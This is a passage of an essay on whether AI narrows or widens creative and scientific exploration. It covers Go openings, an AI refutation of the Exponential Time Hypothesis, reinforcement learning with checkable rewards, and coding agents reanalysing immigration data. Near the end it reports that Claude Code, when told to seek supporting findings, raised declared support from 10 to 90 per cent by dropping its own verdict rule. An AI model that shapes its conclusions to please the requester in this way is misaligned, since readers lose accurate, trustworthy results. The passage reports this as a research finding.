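However, professionals may have been converging before AlphaGo. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports research covering four centuries of games, which found that AI caused only a modest and short-lived disruption. The variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s, then fell as players moved from many small groups into a few large ones. In a study that started in 2015, this much older trend could easily look like an effect of AI.

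In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) treated each position as a network of stone groups and disputed areas, and calculated how strongly one move could affect the rest of the board. This "tension" was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo, around the time weaker Go programs were improving. Professionals now leave more fights unresolved at once, as strong programs do, but they haven't adopted the programs' simpler habits, such as playing far from the previous move.

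Together, these studies suggest a burst of new play followed by a new set of conventions, which looks more like a one-time shift than a self-reinforcing narrowing. The evidence from chess is less reassuring but also weaker. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that groups of online players with more experience of AI feedback used less varied openings, with a correlation of −0.59. But ambitious players may both seek more feedback and prefer the openings that experts recommend, which would produce the same pattern even if feedback had no effect on their choices.

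People can keep using a strategy that a machine discovered after the machine is gone. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which only 1 person in 600 found a counterintuitive strategy alone. When researchers put three trained programs into the first generation of players, the strategy spread and survived through four later generations that contained only people.

### An accepted hypothesis falls

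Success at Go might not carry over to research, because Go has fixed rules and a small board. In October 2026, AI systems refuted a hypothesis that much of theoretical computer science depended on.

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains with switches. Each rule in a list names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The question is whether any setting of all the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many practical problems in chip design and scheduling can be written in this form.

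Researchers knew some shortcuts, but all of them still took exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method can avoid this. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, holds that for some number *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ time for *n* switches. If *c* were 0.1, every ten extra switches would double the work.

OpenAI's model found a method that beats this for every *c*. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, it is 2 raised to a power of order

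*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*)

The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the power eventually falls below *cn* however small *c* is. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore any constant factor, it is 1 for 65,536 switches and reaches one half only at about 10⁷⁷. The result therefore matters for what is possible in principle, but it won't speed up scheduling software soon.

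Computer scientists had used ETH to argue that other problems are hard. For example, if ETH were true, finding *k* people in a network who all know one another could take roughly as long as checking every group of *k*. These results, and those that relied on a stronger version of the hypothesis, have lost their support, but Fortnow points out that their conclusions may still be true. The new method doesn't help with some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, remains open.

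This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a system trained on the past can only repeat what people accept. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that researchers had generally believed ETH and that hundreds of papers assumed it. A model that only repeated those papers would have repeated that assumption.

Two companies' models reached the refutation at almost the same time. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its method on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. The result was new, but both models reached the same conclusion. This lack of variety is no cause for concern when the shared conclusion is correct.

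OpenAI announced a second major result alongside ETH, a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. As 杨 explains, Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991 that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so they are usually far less concentrated than at their peak. Three mathematicians proved this in two dimensions in 2019, and OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. The model confirmed an existing conjecture, so the novelty was in its method, which depended on constructing an additional equation.

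Earlier that month, OpenAI had released 372 results from a model it gave about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the results solve the whole problem and another 27 per cent solve special cases. Only 21 per cent are counterexamples, so the model was mostly producing general proofs.

### What a checkable reward contributes

In each of these cases, an answer could be judged without relying on anyone's approval. The rules of Go determine the winner. Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs step by step, can confirm a proof that no mathematician has read. Both companies used it on their ETH refutations. A reward computed from such outcomes is called a checkable reward, and it doesn't penalise an answer for looking strange.

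Selecting for human approval would probably have been a worse way to find new solutions. Commentators doubted AlphaGo's move 37 at first, and a panel asked in 2025 to rank research plans would have had good reason to mark down an attempt to refute ETH. Any preference among raters for typical text would have made this worse.

Checks also make a wide search practical. A developer can let a model fail on 3,600 problems if software can pick out many of the successes. Software can't yet confirm every success. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the 372 results came with a full Lean certificate. By the time they wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Outside experts had to review a physics result in OpenAI's October announcement because it had no Lean proof.

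Checking answers and searching widely do not supply the ideas. Anthropic's paper lists 92 references, ranging from satisfiability to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. This suggests that the model combined work from fields that researchers seldom connect, and all of that work came from people. The companies have not disclosed enough about training for outsiders to tell how much of the success came from checkable rewards and how much from scale, reading or search.

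There is evidence that training on checkable rewards narrows the range of solutions a model tries. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions trained on problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when each had many attempts, often a hundred or more.

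Training can raise a model's score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one hypothetical problem on 20 per cent of attempts and another on 1 per cent. After training, it solves the first on 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt rises from 10.5 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost sure to solve the first and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the second, for an average of 96 per cent. The trained model averages 50 per cent because it still never solves the second.

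One likely cause is that training can reinforce only methods the model uses. Suppose two methods both work, but the model uses the second in only 5 per cent of attempts. In a batch of eight attempts, the second method has about a two-in-three chance of not appearing, in which case only the first can be rewarded. The first then becomes more common, and the second appears even less often in later batches. This resembles the urn with strengthened feedback, even though every reward is accurate and no one's taste affects it.

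Silver, Huang and colleagues found that the AlphaGo network they trained to win beat the one they trained to copy human moves in more than 80 per cent of games, but the copying network was better at suggesting moves for the search to examine. They supposed this was because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas training on wins aims for the single best one. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that AlphaZero, a later program, began by treating all opening moves in chess alike and narrowed its choices as it learned. Recorded human play instead moved over five centuries from an overwhelming preference for one first move to a more even mix.

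Yue and colleagues' conclusion has drawn two important replies. Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that a base model given many attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In one popular mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right answer about 63 per cent of the time. When Wen and colleagues counted only answers whose reasoning another model judged sound, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even with many attempts. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model learned to solve some problems that its base model failed however many attempts it had. Where the base model was already strong, the trained model gained less or solved a narrower range of problems than before.

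The first reply shows that counting correct answers can make a base model look better than it is, and the second shows that the narrowing isn't inevitable. Neither shows that training with checkable rewards preserves variety by default. In the Olmo 3 experiments, models trained this way directly from the base model did keep most of their variety. The loss seems to depend on how long and varied the training is, and on whether developers keep searching widely afterwards.

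### Solving a problem without understanding it

A proof checker confirms that a theorem is true, but mathematicians want more than that from a proof. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields. They argue that famous problems were valuable because a solution was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and put into textbooks. They consider solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and argue that a company that pursues solutions at speed may damage that understanding.

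Supervisors choose problems partly to develop students' skills, and the medallists worry that a student who gets a finished proof from a machine may not develop them. Rushed announcements also leave little time to isolate new methods or credit earlier work.

The ETH refutation gives some support to both sides. 许 reports, in Chinese, that Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, called the first version OpenAI sent "completely unreadable". But Fortnow notes that two computer scientists soon posted proofs written to be simple. OpenAI now describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

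In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Google DeepMind mathematician Timothy Nguyen agrees with the medallists that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that its meaning has always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb, and groups of mathematicians may come to interpret machine proofs in the same way. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such proofs are beyond understanding, but it doesn't explain who will interpret hundreds of papers at once or what reward they will get.

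The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more sympathetic to the results than the medallists are, but he also gives a practical reason to care about understanding. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he expects that if the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 papers, they could use them to do new things, some of them practically useful. He adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI.

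The dispute affects the search for new solutions because these systems were answering questions that people had already asked. Sogge's conjecture dates from 1991 and ETH from 1999. If fewer people learn to pose such problems, AI systems could keep finding novel answers to an unchanging set of questions, though nobody has data on this yet. AI systems may also learn to pose good questions, but checking whether a question is good is much harder than checking whether an answer is true.

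### Whether science is covering less ground

The largest study of AI's effect on research topics is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in Nature in 2026. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Most of these papers did not use chatbots, because the records go back decades and include older kinds of machine learning.

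Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI research covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics, measured by the spread of the papers' embeddings. Papers that built on the same AI study also engaged with one another 22 per cent less. This resembles the finding on AI-assisted short stories, where writers benefited individually but their stories were less varied as a collection.

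The career figures are weak evidence that AI caused the success. Scientists in rich laboratories can more easily use AI and publish many papers. Prolific scientists also have more chances to try AI. If every paper had a 5 per cent chance of involving AI, 14 per cent of scientists with three papers would have used it, compared with 79 per cent of those with 30. AI use would then be correlated with productivity even if AI made no difference to anyone's work.

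The contraction is harder to explain away, but it is small and has more than one possible cause. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, which could place them closer in an embedding even when their subjects differ. A narrower set of AI papers doesn't make science as a whole narrower unless it replaces other work, because the number of papers on both old and new topics can grow.

Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws research towards subjects with plenty of data. This is plausible even without a preference for conventional ideas, because a scientist with a powerful tool for analysing large datasets will tend to choose a question that has a large dataset. Questions with little data then attract less work, which produces less data for the next scientist. The study is consistent with this loop but doesn't establish it. A better test would give some laboratories, chosen at random,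 access to a tool and follow their choice of topics for several years.

### Forty analyses of the same data

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, June 2026) is a more controlled comparison of how agents do research once somebody has chosen the question. Claude Code and Codex each worked on a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data: does immigration reduce public support for social policy? Each agent carried out the whole analysis 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs, and had to choose measures, countries and statistical methods each time.

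The table compares them with 20 of the human teams, chosen at random. The last three columns give the share of estimates that found no clear effect, a clear fall in support or a clear rise, with each team or run counting equally.

| Who did the analysis | Estimates | No clear effect | Fall in support | Rise in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 342 | 58.5% | 22.1% | 19.4% |
| Claude Code | 1,058 | 76.8% | 19.3% | 3.8% |
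| Codex | 359 | 60.8% | 23.4% | 15.8% |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex used as wide a variety of methods as the human teams, and that Claude Code used a wider one. Like the human teams, both agents usually found no clear effect in the data.

This is good evidence against the simplest fear of homogenisation, but the ideas varied less than the number of estimates suggests. An agent can produce dozens of estimates by working through every combination of a few choices. The agents' plans were also more alike in size, ranging from 14 to 21 combinations, while the human plans ranged from 4 to 21. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95 per cent of its runs. When combining several attitudes into one scale, both agents seem to have used a more uniform set of questions than people did. The agents could also search the web, so they may have found the human teams' published methods.

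More worryingly, a varied set of analyses offers little protection if the person asking can choose the conclusion. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents an anti-immigration outlook, the agents chose different methods but reached much the same estimates and conclusions, whereas human teams' prior views had been associated with their results. But when the researchers told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs declaring support rose from 10 to 90 per cent. The estimates hardly changed; Claude Code had left out the rule for turning them into a verdict.

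### When no test can settle the matter

Social policy contains questions of both kinds. A government can measure whether a programme reduced poverty, though this may take years and other events may obscure the programme's effect. It cannot determine by measurement how much poverty reduction justifies a given loss of liberty. Likewise, the planning office cannot use a flood simulation to decide how much the neighbours' fondness for an unbroken row of gables should count.

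A developer who wants to train a model on such questions needs another signal, usually raters' approval, and this brings back the pressures towards familiar answers. An unfamiliar proposal has to please raters when they first see it, whereas AlphaGo's move 37 only had to help win the game. A model can still produce unusual moral arguments on request, but training will favour them only if the raters do.

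One partial substitute is a proof checker, which could confirm that a moral conclusion follows from its premises. This would expose some bad arguments, but people would still have to decide whether to accept the premises. Developers can also reward consistency, which reduced models' social bias in experiments by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, but even a fully consistent set of judgements can be wrong.

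Checkable facts can help change a norm because many moral disputes are partly factual. Some nineteenth-century judges held that workers had accepted the risk of a colleague's carelessness. Learning how many injured workers went without compensation might have persuaded some of these judges to change the rule, but they couldn't have determined from that number what employers owed.
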